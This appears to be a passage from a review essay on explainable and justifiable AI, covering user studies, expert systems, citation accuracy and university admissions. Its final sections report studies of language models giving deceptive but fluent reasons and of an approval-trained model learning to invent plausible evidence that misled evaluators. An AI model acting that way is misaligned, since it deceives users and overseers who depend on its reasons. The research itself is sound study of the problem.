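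Explanations can both help and harm users in the same experiment. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, 200 people sorted items by price with help from an AI, and some of them saw feature-based explanations. The explanations directly reduced the number of times that consulting the AI made a decision worse. They also made people think the AI was more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and these attitudes were associated with a higher number of harmful consultations. The two effects would partly cancel out in an average over all participants, which may be one reason pooled gains are so small.

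### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail because they don't help people verify that the AI's answer is correct. In this view, an account of the system's reasoning is useful only to the extent that it helps them do so, and in most tasks no method of explanation could make checking easy.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) used mazes in five studies with 731 people. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it runs into a wall. Earlier work had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If following the explanation is nearly as much work as solving the maze, it makes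 sense to accept the AI's answer.

The results fitted this account. Over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and explanations reduced it in some conditions. Lay people can therefore use an explanation to catch a mistake when the explanation makes the mistake easy to find.

The statin patient's feature attributions fail Fok and Weld's test, and paying her more or giving her a clearer chart would not change that. Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings apply to tasks in which checking takes a lot of effort, but she cannot check at all without information from somewhere else.

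Fok and Weld's "only" may be too strong, because a patient who spots a false entry about herself has a reason to reject the answer even if she doesn't know the right one. The theory also depends on what counts as good reliance. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy given what the person could know. If a patient follows a system with an excellent record and it turns out to be wrong, she does badly by the first standard and well by the second. Most experiments use the outcome-graded standard, which is harder to meet for a person who can't verify anything.

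To help people check its answer, a system could show them the evidence for it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, four of which it had judged wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. All participants could open two documents beside the verdict. According to one, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

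Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. It made no detectable difference whether they also read an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or only a sentence restating the result. Participants said they had relied on the documents more than on anything else, and 205 of the 208 opened at least one. Warren and colleagues contrast this with studies of AI answers that linked to outside sources, in which between 10% and 28% of people clicked a link.

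This gives some support to the view that people can use evidence they can read for themselves. It doesn't prove that the documents caused the good judgement, because every group had them. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The explanations may also have discouraged checking, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. But some participants used the explanations and documents together. "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic," one wrote.

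Warren and colleagues had removed the source names from the documents, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its style. Some took statistics as a sign of quality.

A confidence score is a simpler aid than a set of documents. In the same experiment, participants used 63% of the verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. Cau and Spano compared explanations in two studies, one on loan approvals and one on screening job candidates, and in both the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of the results. People evidently pay attention to such numbers, but they should do so only if the numbers are accurate. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which stating the system's accuracy increased trust even when the figure was 50%.

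### Experts misread explanations too

Experiments with doctors only partly support the assumption, made in the criticism of explainable AI, that experts can do what lay people can't. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI support. The average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on other lesions was 79.9% with the AI's prediction and 82.7% when the system also explained it. This gain is larger than most of those in Haag's analysis, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

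A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that explanations improved doctors' diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and raised their trust in 24 of 33 assessments. These counts don't account for the size of the effects or the quality of the studies. They also include improvements that can't be attributed to explanations alone. In one neurosurgical study, performance rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the AI's predictions may account for most of the improvement.

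A persuasive explanation can lead doctors to trust wrong advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", because explaining a black-box model can leave people with more trust than the system deserves. Prior knowledge may even contribute to the problem. Research described in *Transparent AI* found that experts tend to trust explanations that match their beliefs, while lay people's trust depended on how faithful the explanation was to the model. If this finding holds up, lay people avoid one of the experts' errors, though a faithful explanation of a bad model could still mislead them.

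These results contradict one version of the criticism, that explanations work for experts and fail for everyone else. Knowledge of the subject doesn't guarantee that someone will read an explanation well. But the results don't show that non-experts can manage without that knowledge. The AI hardly helped the journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study, with or without explanations. They resisted its mistakes because they could already judge news for themselves. Experts' independent opinions seem to protect them from bad advice, and a lay person doesn't acquire such an opinion by reading an explanation.

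Explanations may still help experts in a way that Fok and Weld's theory leaves out. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who had first seen an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at matching their confidence to their actual ability. This is useful when deciding whether to delegate, even if they could not verify a particular answer.

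### Crowd workers and patients

Most of the lay people in these experiments were crowd workers or students. Warren and colleagues paid participants £4.50 for about half an hour, and Baer and colleagues paid £3 for a task they expected to take 20 minutes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that having money at stake changes how much people over-rely on AI, so having their health at stake probably does too. A patient may also be frightened or ill, and no experiment described here tested people in that state.

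Crowd workers are not typical of the public. Baer and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half of Warren and colleagues' participants had one. They probably cope with charts and documents better than the average patient would, so their failures are better evidence about patients than their successes. But a patient also knows her own history, and she couldn't use that knowledge in an experiment about songs or jagged lines. She can also take a week over the decision and ask a pharmacist, while Warren and colleagues' participants had five minutes for each claim.

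Because researchers assign people to groups at random, they can usually attribute a difference between the groups to the explanation rather than to the kind of person who reads explanations. The near-absence of a difference in Haag's analysis is therefore good evidence against the general claim that explaining an output improves people's decisions, but much weaker evidence about any particular design, patient or disease.

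Rates of over-reliance are the figures least likely to hold outside experiments. Researchers make their systems err far more often than a usable product would so that they can collect enough mistakes. The AI misjudged a quarter of the news items in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment and half of the claims in Warren and colleagues', and participants saw its mistakes within minutes. Someone who uses a good system at home might see hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one, and may have stopped checking by then.

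## How a system can be built to justify its advice

An output such as "12%" contains no reasons for believing it, so a system can justify its advice only if the reasons come from somewhere else. Experts may write them into the program or attach them to the training examples. The institution that uses the system may state them, or a language model may compose them on request. The ways a justification can go wrong depend largely on the source of its reasons.

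### Rules and the principles behind them

The first AI systems to give reasons were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had written with the help of specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, and asked the doctor for any that were missing. The doctor could type "why" after a question to see the rule the program was testing, or "how" after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

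These displays were faithful, since the program had used those rules. According to Mueller and colleagues, systems of this generation were largely designed to put their internal goals and strategies into words. But MYCIN's rules did not include the medical reasons behind them. William Clancey, who worked on the project and later co-wrote Mueller and colleagues' review, gave the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule included only the drug and the child's age, so a doctor who typed "why" would never see that reason. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die of an infection that nothing else will treat.

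William Swartout tried to fill this gap in *XPLAIN* (1983). An earlier program advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes dangerous at doses not far above the useful ones. The program could list its steps but not the medical reasons for them, because its programmers had never put those reasons into the code. Swartout instead gave the computer a set of medical facts, such as that digitalis and too much calcium in the blood both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. He also gave it general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that makes its side effects more likely. Software then wrote a new advice program by applying the principles to the facts, and recorded how it had derived each step.

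If a doctor asked XPLAIN why it needed a patient's calcium level, it could trace the step back to its origin and reply that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug. MYCIN would have displayed only a rule connecting calcium with the dose. XPLAIN's reply is a justification, and it is also a faithful explanation because the program was derived from the principles the reply cites. Later designs mostly lack this advantage because neural networks are not derived from medical principles. XPLAIN's justifications were still only as good as the facts and principles people had entered, and only a doctor could judge those.

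Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether users respond to reasons like these. They showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated auditing system, along with three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the steps from the data to the conclusion, a justification gave the grounds for those steps, and a strategy explanation described the overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

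This experiment is often cited as evidence for justification, but all the participants were professionals, who could tell a good reason for doubting a company's accounts from a bad one. It doesn't show that justifications would help people who know nothing about auditing. It also measured how far the participants accepted the advice, which doesn't show that justifications helped them reject bad advice.

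### Training a model on reasons

Writing out all the relevant medicine by hand is slow, and a model that learns from examples doesn't need it. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way for such a model to still give experts' reasons. The paper compares the method to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through old applications with her and tells her which to reject and why, such as too low a salary or too much debt. She later gives the same kinds of reasons for her own decisions.

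Training data normally pair each case with the right answer. TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) requires an expert to add a reason to each pair. In the simplest version, the software merges the answer and the reason into one label. Hind and colleagues give the example of eight cancer patients who each receive one of three treatments. Doctors chose treatment A for two reasons, treatment B for two others and treatment C for a fifth, so the three treatments become five labels. An ordinary learning algorithm learns to predict these labels, and the software splits each prediction back into a treatment and a reason.

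TED works with neural networks as well as simpler models. The wording suits the audience because an expert chose it, and the company can keep the model secret. TED gives only reasons that experts supplied, so an auditor can ask for the full list of grounds on which a bank will refuse a loan. Hind and colleagues expect that experts who have to write down a reason for every decision will find it harder to justify the biased ones, so some of the bias in the training data may be exposed.

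They tested the method on two artificial datasets, one about the best move in noughts and crosses and one about loan repayment, because real data with reasons attached were not readily available. They report that the model's reasons matched those in the test data with high accuracy, and that adding reasons did not make the predictions worse.

However, the reason is also a prediction, so it can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose cardiologists gave "high cholesterol" as the reason for prescribing statins to many of the older patients in the training data. The model might learn to give that reason for older patients in general, including a 70-year-old woman with normal cholesterol. She could catch this mistake by checking her test results, but they wouldn't help her notice a reason that is true but doesn't justify the treatment. The list of reasons is also fixed, so a patient whose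 circumstances the experts never considered will still get a reason from it.

### A second model that supplies the reasons

Muralidharan and colleagues propose "Justifiable AI", a hypothetical design with two models. The first, which may be entirely opaque, recommends a treatment, and the second generates one or more arguments for that recommendation without relying on a fixed list. In the case of Alice, the cancer patient who hoped to see her granddaughter's birth, such an argument revealed an assumption about her priorities that she could reject.

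Muralidharan and colleagues adapt the idea from software that identifies birds in photographs. One model names the species. A second combines general facts about that species with a description of the photograph to produce a sentence on why the bird is, say, a western grebe. The sentence might mention the bird's long white neck, which is a good reason to think it is a western grebe, even if the first model had relied on the water in the background.

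The medical version uses the patient's symptoms, history and rough preferences instead of a photograph, and information about each treatment's likely effects and drawbacks instead of facts about species. The second model uses these to work out what a patient would have to care about for the treatment to be worth choosing. For example, a drug that adds two months of life but causes some discomfort suits only patients who would accept that discomfort for the extra time. Muralidharan and colleagues think that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make such a system more realistic.

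An alternative is to collect the patient's preferences first and have the system find the treatment that fits them best. Muralidharan and colleagues object that a questionnaire detailed enough to cover everything a patient might care about would be impractically long, while a short one would miss what is unusual about her. Her answers can also go out of date. For example, a patient who didn't want another six months of suffering might change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant. Justifiable AI needs only a rough idea of the patient's values, because the justification includes the system's assumptions about them, which she can correct.

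The main weakness is that the second model starts from a conclusion and searches for support. If the first model is wrong, the second may still produce a plausible argument for its mistake. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on the doctor and the patient to notice the mistake. It would be sensible to let the second model return a result of "no good argument found", which would warn them both.

### Chatbots and their sources

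Similarly, a chatbot uses a single model to produce both the recommendation and the reasons. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should use this ability deliberately. In its example, a system recommends changing the dose of a medicine. Ordinary explainable AI would report that age contributed +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. The paper proposes that a language model instead explain why the change makes clinical sense for this patient, in words suited to the reader, and answer follow-up questions.

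Meske and colleagues developed ten design principles after reviewing the literature, interviewing and observing six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewing six AI experts. The nursing staff varied in training and first language, which matters because the same text has to work for a registered nurse and for a trainee who is still learning German. The study produced the principles and five screen mock-ups, so it doesn't show whether anyone makes better decisions with such a system. One idea behind the design is to favour, where appropriate, explanations that are plausible in context over full detail about the algorithm. This makes the text easier to follow, but a plausible reason can be false, and Meske and colleagues raise the question of how to keep such explanations faithful and medically valid.

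Many chatbots also cite sources. Typically, software searches the web for pages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links. Readers can then check the answer without relying on the model. If the chatbot tells the statin patient that the drug lowers her risk by a quarter and links to a trial, she can compare that figure with the trial's results, however the model arrived at it. But the link helps her only if the source supports the claim, and the model can cite one that doesn't.

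In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven language models and checked whether the cited sources supported each statement in the answers. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. The checking was automatic, but doctors who reviewed a sample largely agreed with the results.

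The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) found a similar problem with news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may well be lower now. An unsupported statement can also be true, but a reader who trusts it because of the link has been misled about the evidence.

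Errors are hardest to notice when the source is genuine and contains the number quoted. Suppose the chatbot tells the statin patient how many heart attacks the drug prevents per 100 people, and cites a trial in people who had already had a heart attack. Those patients start with a much higher risk, so the drug prevents more heart attacks among them than it would among healthy women of 58. She could open the link, find the figure and conclude that the chatbot was right, whereas a doctor would first check who had taken part in the trial.

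### Whether software should write justifications

Babic and colleagues doubt that software should write justifications, at least when they involve value judgements. They argue that the facts in a model's training data cannot determine which ethical principle it should follow. For example, records of how long transplant patients of different ages survived cannot show whether a hospital should give a kidney to the patient who would live longest with it or to the one who has waited longest.

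Developers might try to get round this by training a model on what most people believe is right. The Moral Machine project collected such opinions by asking people whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Babic and colleagues reply that a majority can be wrong, and that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. They still see a role for public opinion, and one of them has argued for using it in deliberation that adjusts principles and intuitions until they fit together. But they think people have to do the deliberating, and conclude that justifications should generally not be automated.

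They also argue that having to justify a decision can make people stop and think, which is a reason to require justifications but also a reason against automating them. A hospital that writes down "we treat the sickest patients first" may notice that it is turning away far more Black patients than white ones, and ask whether its measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. If software writes the sentence and nobody reads it critically, the hospital loses that chance to notice the problem.

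This conflicts with Justifiable AI less than it seems to, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu is an author of both proposals. The second model can make a conditional statement, such as "palliative care is the better choice if you care more about comfort than about living six months longer", without judging which values are right. Whether the statement is true depends on medical facts and a little logic, and the patient decides whether the condition applies to her.

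The same approach works less well for the kidney queue. Tom may think waiting time should matter most, while the patient ahead of him thinks expected benefit should. Each could learn from a conditional justification which values would support the ranking, but the hospital would still have to choose between those values. When a decision distributes something among several people, somebody with the authority to set the priorities has to do so before software can apply them.

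### Stating the norms openly

*Beyond explainability* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2022) bases justification on norms that people have stated. Tajouri and colleagues describe this framework as requiring a justification to appeal to a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. In Henin and Le Métayer's system, Algocate, a person affected by a decision can ask questions and challenge the answers.

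Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a refused loan. The bank tells the applicant that her debts exceed 45% of her income, and that its policy, which follows national credit rules, does not allow loans above that level. She replies that a new permanent job has raised her income. The bank answers that the rule protects borrowers from taking on too much debt, and that in fairness it must apply the same standard to everyone.

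Because the norm is explicit, she can check whether that answer is a good one. Suppose she pays €950 a month on her debts. With her old income of €2,000 the ratio was 47.5%, but with her new income of €2,200 it is about 43%, which is within the 45% limit. She isn't asking for an exception, so the bank's appeal to equal treatment doesn't address her objection. She can work this out with a calculator, without knowing anything about the bank's model. But she can't tell from this whether the limit is sensible, and a decision can comply with a bad norm. Tajouri and colleagues, who judge a justification by whether its recipient accepts it, also doubt that a justification always needs an external norm.

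Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose four principles for designing justifications for decision subjects.

- *Normative*: it describes the values and intentions behind the system, not its technical features.
- *Argumentative*: it includes the points of view of different people with a stake in the system.
- *Challengeable*: it invites the reader to disagree and does not present itself as the final authority.
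- *Relational*: it suits the relationship between the people who give it and those who receive it, such as a public agency and a job-seeker.

Kolářová and Schmude apply these principles to a system that the Austrian employment agency, AMS, planned to use to rate job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors would have used the ratings to help decide what support to offer, but the rollout stopped in 2020. Kolářová and Schmude designed two information sheets for the people it would have rated. The first addresses whether a wrong rating could harm them, and gives arguments on both sides. One argument might be that it could not, because a counsellor makes the final decision, and another that it could, because a busy counsellor will rarely overrule the computer. The second sheet lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system.

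These sheets justify the system as a whole and would be the same for every job-seeker. They could help someone decide whether to object to being rated at all, but not whether her own rating was right. An agency's list of its principles isn't evidence that it follows them, so Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether it does. They accept that without such evidence, an institution could adjust its justifications to please readers while the system discriminated against them. They therefore want institutions to provide explanations and justifications together.

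People can also be involved before there is any decision to justify. The designers of a system for distributing donated food built it with members of the local community, who chose how much weight to give to considerations such as income, access to food and travel time. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. Involving people this way is harder for a national agency with hundreds of thousands of clients.

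### French university admissions

Tajouri and colleagues apply their framework to Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to French universities. Its predecessor, APB, sometimes drew lots between equally good candidates for popular courses such as medicine and law. France's highest administrative court found in December 2017 that this had no legal basis, and Parcoursup replaced APB the following year. Students list up to ten choices without ranking them. The platform matches students with places using the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a standard method of pairing two groups according to their preferences. Each university sets its own criteria, and some departments assess applicants with local algorithms while others assess them by hand.

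Rejected applicants can appeal to the regional education authority, which receives about 23,000 appeals a year, or ask the university for its reasons. A department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period. At ten minutes each, 1,000 replies would take one person about four weeks of full-time work, so departments often send standard letters, some generated by software.

Tajouri and colleagues use their four models of communication (technical, norm-oriented, expressive and communicative) to analyse why these replies fail to satisfy applicants.

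| Model | What applicants get | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help focused on the platform and its algorithm | Advice on which courses to apply for |
| Norm-oriented | Assurance that the process is legal | A process in which good students get the course they want |
| Expressive | Praise for an efficient matching system | Recognition of their work as individuals |
| Communicative | Little or no chance to reply | A conversation with someone who can reconsider |

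The norm-oriented row shows the limits of Henin and Le Métayer's approach. Even if the ministry states its norms clearly and complies with all of them, a student with excellent grades may reject the justification because she believes in a different norm, that merit should decide. Citing the law more precisely won't persuade her. But her dissatisfaction doesn't prove the decision was wrong. If a course has 100 places and 300 excellent applicants, 200 of them will be disappointed under any system.

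A better design would at least tell a rejected applicant which criteria the department used, how many places there were and how she compared with the last person admitted. Software could put this together for every applicant, but it couldn't provide the conversation she wants with someone who can change the decision. Whether a university should pay for that conversation depends more on its budget than on AI.

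### A justification for the statin patient

The statin patient's case is simpler because the decision affects mainly her. With figures invented for illustration, a system like the one Muralidharan and colleagues describe could give her this justification:

> The system recommends a statin. It estimates that you have a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Researchers followed 4,000 women with about the same estimate for ten years, and 490 had one. Trials suggest that a statin would lower your risk to about 9%. If 100 women like you took it for ten years, about 3 would avoid a heart attack or stroke because of it, 9 would have one anyway, and 88 would not have had one even without the drug. About 5 would get muscle aches. This recommendation assumes that you would take a daily tablet and accept a 5% chance of muscle aches for a 3% chance of avoiding a heart attack or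 stroke. If you would not, it is reasonable to say no. It also assumes that you take no other regular medicines, because you did not enter any. If you do, it is important to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before you start.

The first paragraph gives evidence that the estimate is right, since 490 out of 4,000 is just over 12%. The second gives evidence about the drug. The third states the values the recommendation depends on and leaves the choice to her. The text doesn't mention how the model used her age or blood pressure.

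TED would give her a much shorter justification, such as "risk above 10% and no conflicting medicine". Experts would have approved that wording in advance, so it is less likely to contain an invented fact. But it leaves out the size of the benefit, which she needs to make her decision. A designer could combine the two approaches by taking every figure from a table that medical staff have checked and using the language model only to arrange the figures and put them into words. Staff would have to keep the table up to date and make sure its figures apply to women like her.

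## Whether non-experts can tell a sound justification from a false one

Critics of explainable AI say that a patient can't judge an account of how a system reached its output. The same objection applies to a justification. Suppose a chatbot tells the 58-year-old patient that researchers followed 4,000 women with her estimated risk, and that 490 of them had a heart attack or stroke. If the true number were 200, her risk would be about 5% instead of 12%, but the chatbot's claim would sound just as plausible to her. She can decide whether the benefit described would be worth taking a daily tablet, but she would find it much harder to check whether the benefit is real.

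### True reasons for almost any decision

An institution can mislead people without inventing figures. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, asked how often a decision-maker could find a respectable justification for a decision, whatever it was. They used records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica. The records include each defendant's criminal history and current charge, a risk score from COMPAS (a program that predicts reoffending), and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. After removing unsuitable records, they used 1,235 of the remaining 6,172 cases as test cases and the other 4,937 as a reference set against which a defendant could check any claim.

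Each justification named one or two facts about the defendant and compared the reoffending rate of people in the reference set who matched those facts to the rate for the whole set. For example, a court might tell a defendant that people charged with a felony who also have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. The facts came from six fields covering criminal record and current charge, and never included race, sex or age. A justification was usable if its facts were true of the defendant and the difference in rates was statistically significant.

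Zhou and Joachims then looked for usable justifications for four sets of decisions. The first set came from COMPAS, and the second from a deliberately racist model that ranked defendants by race alone and labelled the same share of them high risk as COMPAS did. The third came from a perfect model, which correctly predicted who would reoffend, and the fourth was random. A court could have justified 91.49% of the COMPAS decisions, 88.17% of the racist model's and 83.23% of the random ones. It could have justified only 91.65% of the perfect model's decisions, because in the remaining cases every usable justification supported the wrong answer. In 846 of the 1,235 cases, just over 68%, the court could have justified either decision.

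This is possible because every defendant belongs to many groups. Six facts about him, taken one or two at a time, define 21 groups, and the court can test them all and show him only the result that suits it. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of finding a difference where none existed, the chance of at least one false finding among the 21 would be about 66%. A statistician who knew about all the tests would require a stricter threshold, but the defendant sees only one result.

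A stricter threshold would not remove the whole problem, because some of the conflicting patterns are probably real. A defendant might have many past convictions, which are associated with more reoffending, and a type of charge associated with less. Either fact is a genuine reason, but the court misleads him if it mentions only one. He could confirm that reason in the public records and still not know what the court had left out or how much it mattered.

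The study was a simulation in which nobody read the justifications. Zhou and Joachims assumed that a defendant would accept any justification that met their conditions, and that the court wanted to defend its decisions by any means. However, a language model told to argue for a given answer may select reasons in the same way, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### Comparing justifications across cases

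Defendants who compared the reasons they were given might find that the reason for one man's low-risk label also applied to a man labelled high-risk. Zhou and Joachims tested whether auditors could use such conflicts to expose a bad model. For each justification, they took all the test cases it fitted and measured the share that had received the same decision. They called the average of these shares "sufficiency", and a score of 1 means there were no conflicts. The court's software was set up to choose justifications that would score well on this audit. In the table, each justification could use up to three facts.

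| Model behind the decisions | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency if justifications can mention race |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first column of scores would not have helped the auditors much. The racist model scored slightly worse than COMPAS, but even the perfect model scored far below 1, because a short justification always ignores something. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating dishonest justifications from merely simple ones.

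The second column is more revealing. When auditors wrote their own justifications and allowed them to mention race, the racist model's score rose sharply and the others hardly changed. This test needs only the decisions and the case records, so it would work even if the court gave no reasons. But the auditors have to suspect race first, and this model was unusually crude because it used only race. A model that gave race a small weight would presumably be harder to catch. A single defendant couldn't run the test because he has only his own case.

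### A reliable system without reasons against a less reliable one with them

Some philosophers doubt that reasons add anything to a good track record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons for its answers. These philosophers argue that if the two disagree, a user should follow A, whatever reasons B gives.

Defenders of Justifiable AI, in which a second model supplies arguments for the first model's recommendation, reply that it depends on the argument. A is wrong in 1% of cases, and B's argument may show that this is one of them. For example, the argument might be that the patient takes another medicine that is dangerous with the statin.

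The reply is correct, but B's argument must meet a high standard. If there are only two possible answers and the systems make mistakes independently, then in 1,000 cases A would be right and B wrong 198 times, while B would be right and A wrong 8 times. A is therefore right about 96% of the time when they disagree. The user should switch to B only if its argument is at least 25 times as likely to convince her when B is right as when B is wrong. A drug interaction that a pharmacist can confirm might meet that standard, but a persuasive paragraph about cholesterol probably would not.

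A further worry is that B will produce an argument even when it is wrong, and that users will believe it. The defenders give three replies:

- The risk is real, but it is a separate matter from whether a genuine justification gives people a reason to believe the advice.
- Reasons are not a substitute for reliability. Developers can aim for both, and a more reliable system will produce fewer false justifications.
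- However bad people are at finding errors in someone else's reasoning, they are worse at producing sound reasoning of their own. This is why researchers have peer review.

The first reply is fair, but it doesn't help a patient who can't tell which justifications are genuine. The second would help her by improving the advice, but it wouldn't make her a better judge of it. The comparison in the third suits a doctor, who might otherwise work out the treatment herself. It doesn't suit the patient, who lacks a peer reviewer's knowledge of the subject and was never going to write her own case for a statin. Without a justification, she would simply follow the advice or ignore it. Reading one helps her only if it convinces her more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

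### What a convincing reason is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much she could gain. Suppose the system's advice is right 80% of the time. Let r be the share of right advice that comes with reasons she finds convincing, and w the share of wrong advice that does. The chance that convincing advice is right is

0.8 × r / (0.8 × r + 0.2 × w)

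Suppose an AI system gives a non-expert 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If its justifications convince her in 90% of the right cases and 30% of the wrong ones, she finds 720 right and 60 wrong pieces convincing, so the advice that convinces her is right 92% of the time (720 out of 780). Her doubts are useful too, because only 80 of the 220 pieces that fail to convince her are right. If she follows the convincing advice and rejects the rest, she decides correctly 860 times, compared with 800 if she follows all the advice.

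If the reasons convince her in 90% of both the right and the wrong cases, she accepts 720 right and 180 wrong pieces of advice. The chance that convincing advice is right stays at 80%. She decides correctly only 740 times, compared with 800 if she followed everything, because she rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate.

Her gain therefore depends on the ratio of r to w. A company that makes its justifications more persuasive might raise both r and w without changing the ratio.

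### People shown false but fluent reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how false reasons affect people's judgments of news headlines. They asked 589 Americans to rate how true 20 headlines were, from 1 to 5. Participants could change their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict, which was often deliberately wrong. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

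A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the false reason by another 0.72. Most of the harm came from the verdict, but the false reason increased that harm by more than 40% in both cases.

False reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect where participants started, since someone who already thinks a true headline is true has little room to move further. Participants showed some ability to judge the reasons: they believed false headlines less when the AI's reason didn't logically support its verdict. But people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably harder to mislead.

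Even careful readers can mistake a false reason for a true one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, also included trivia questions. In one example, it labels an explanation that an aircraft's black box is matte black as honest. It labels an explanation that the box is bright orange, to make it easier to see after a crash, as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the two labels are reversed. The published results cover only the headlines.

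GPT-3 wrote those false reasons because researchers prompted it to, but a model can also become more misleading without being told to. Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model this way to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Their evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers.

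When Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the model was barely more accurate. It had become better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The model misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval. They used a small, older model and a tight time limit, so the figures won't apply to current chatbots, but developers who train on approval still reward answers for being convincing.

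In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told a more capable model, GPT-4.5, to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The model had short conversations with psychology students about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the first experiment, when students were unsure of their answer, the model changed their minds 76% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 82% if it argued for a wrong one. The difference could be due to chance.

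Students did better when they started out confident. In the first two experiments, they had answered the first question confidently, and the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Their prior knowledge seems to have protected them, as it protected the journalists who judged news items with an AI's help. A patient who asks about statins because she knows nothing about them is more like the unsure students.

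Conversation also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a third experiment, the model argued against answers that students had confidently got right. Simply stating the wrong answer persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Students also could not tell from talking to an assistant that it was unreliable. In the second experiment, where they never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

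Jones and colleagues instructed their model to persuade, which most developers don't do, so ordinary mistakes may be less convincing. Instructions can also protect users. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. People were not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one, but telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A developer can therefore lower w without making users more skilled, although the Florida court shows that selected accurate statements can still mislead.

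### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

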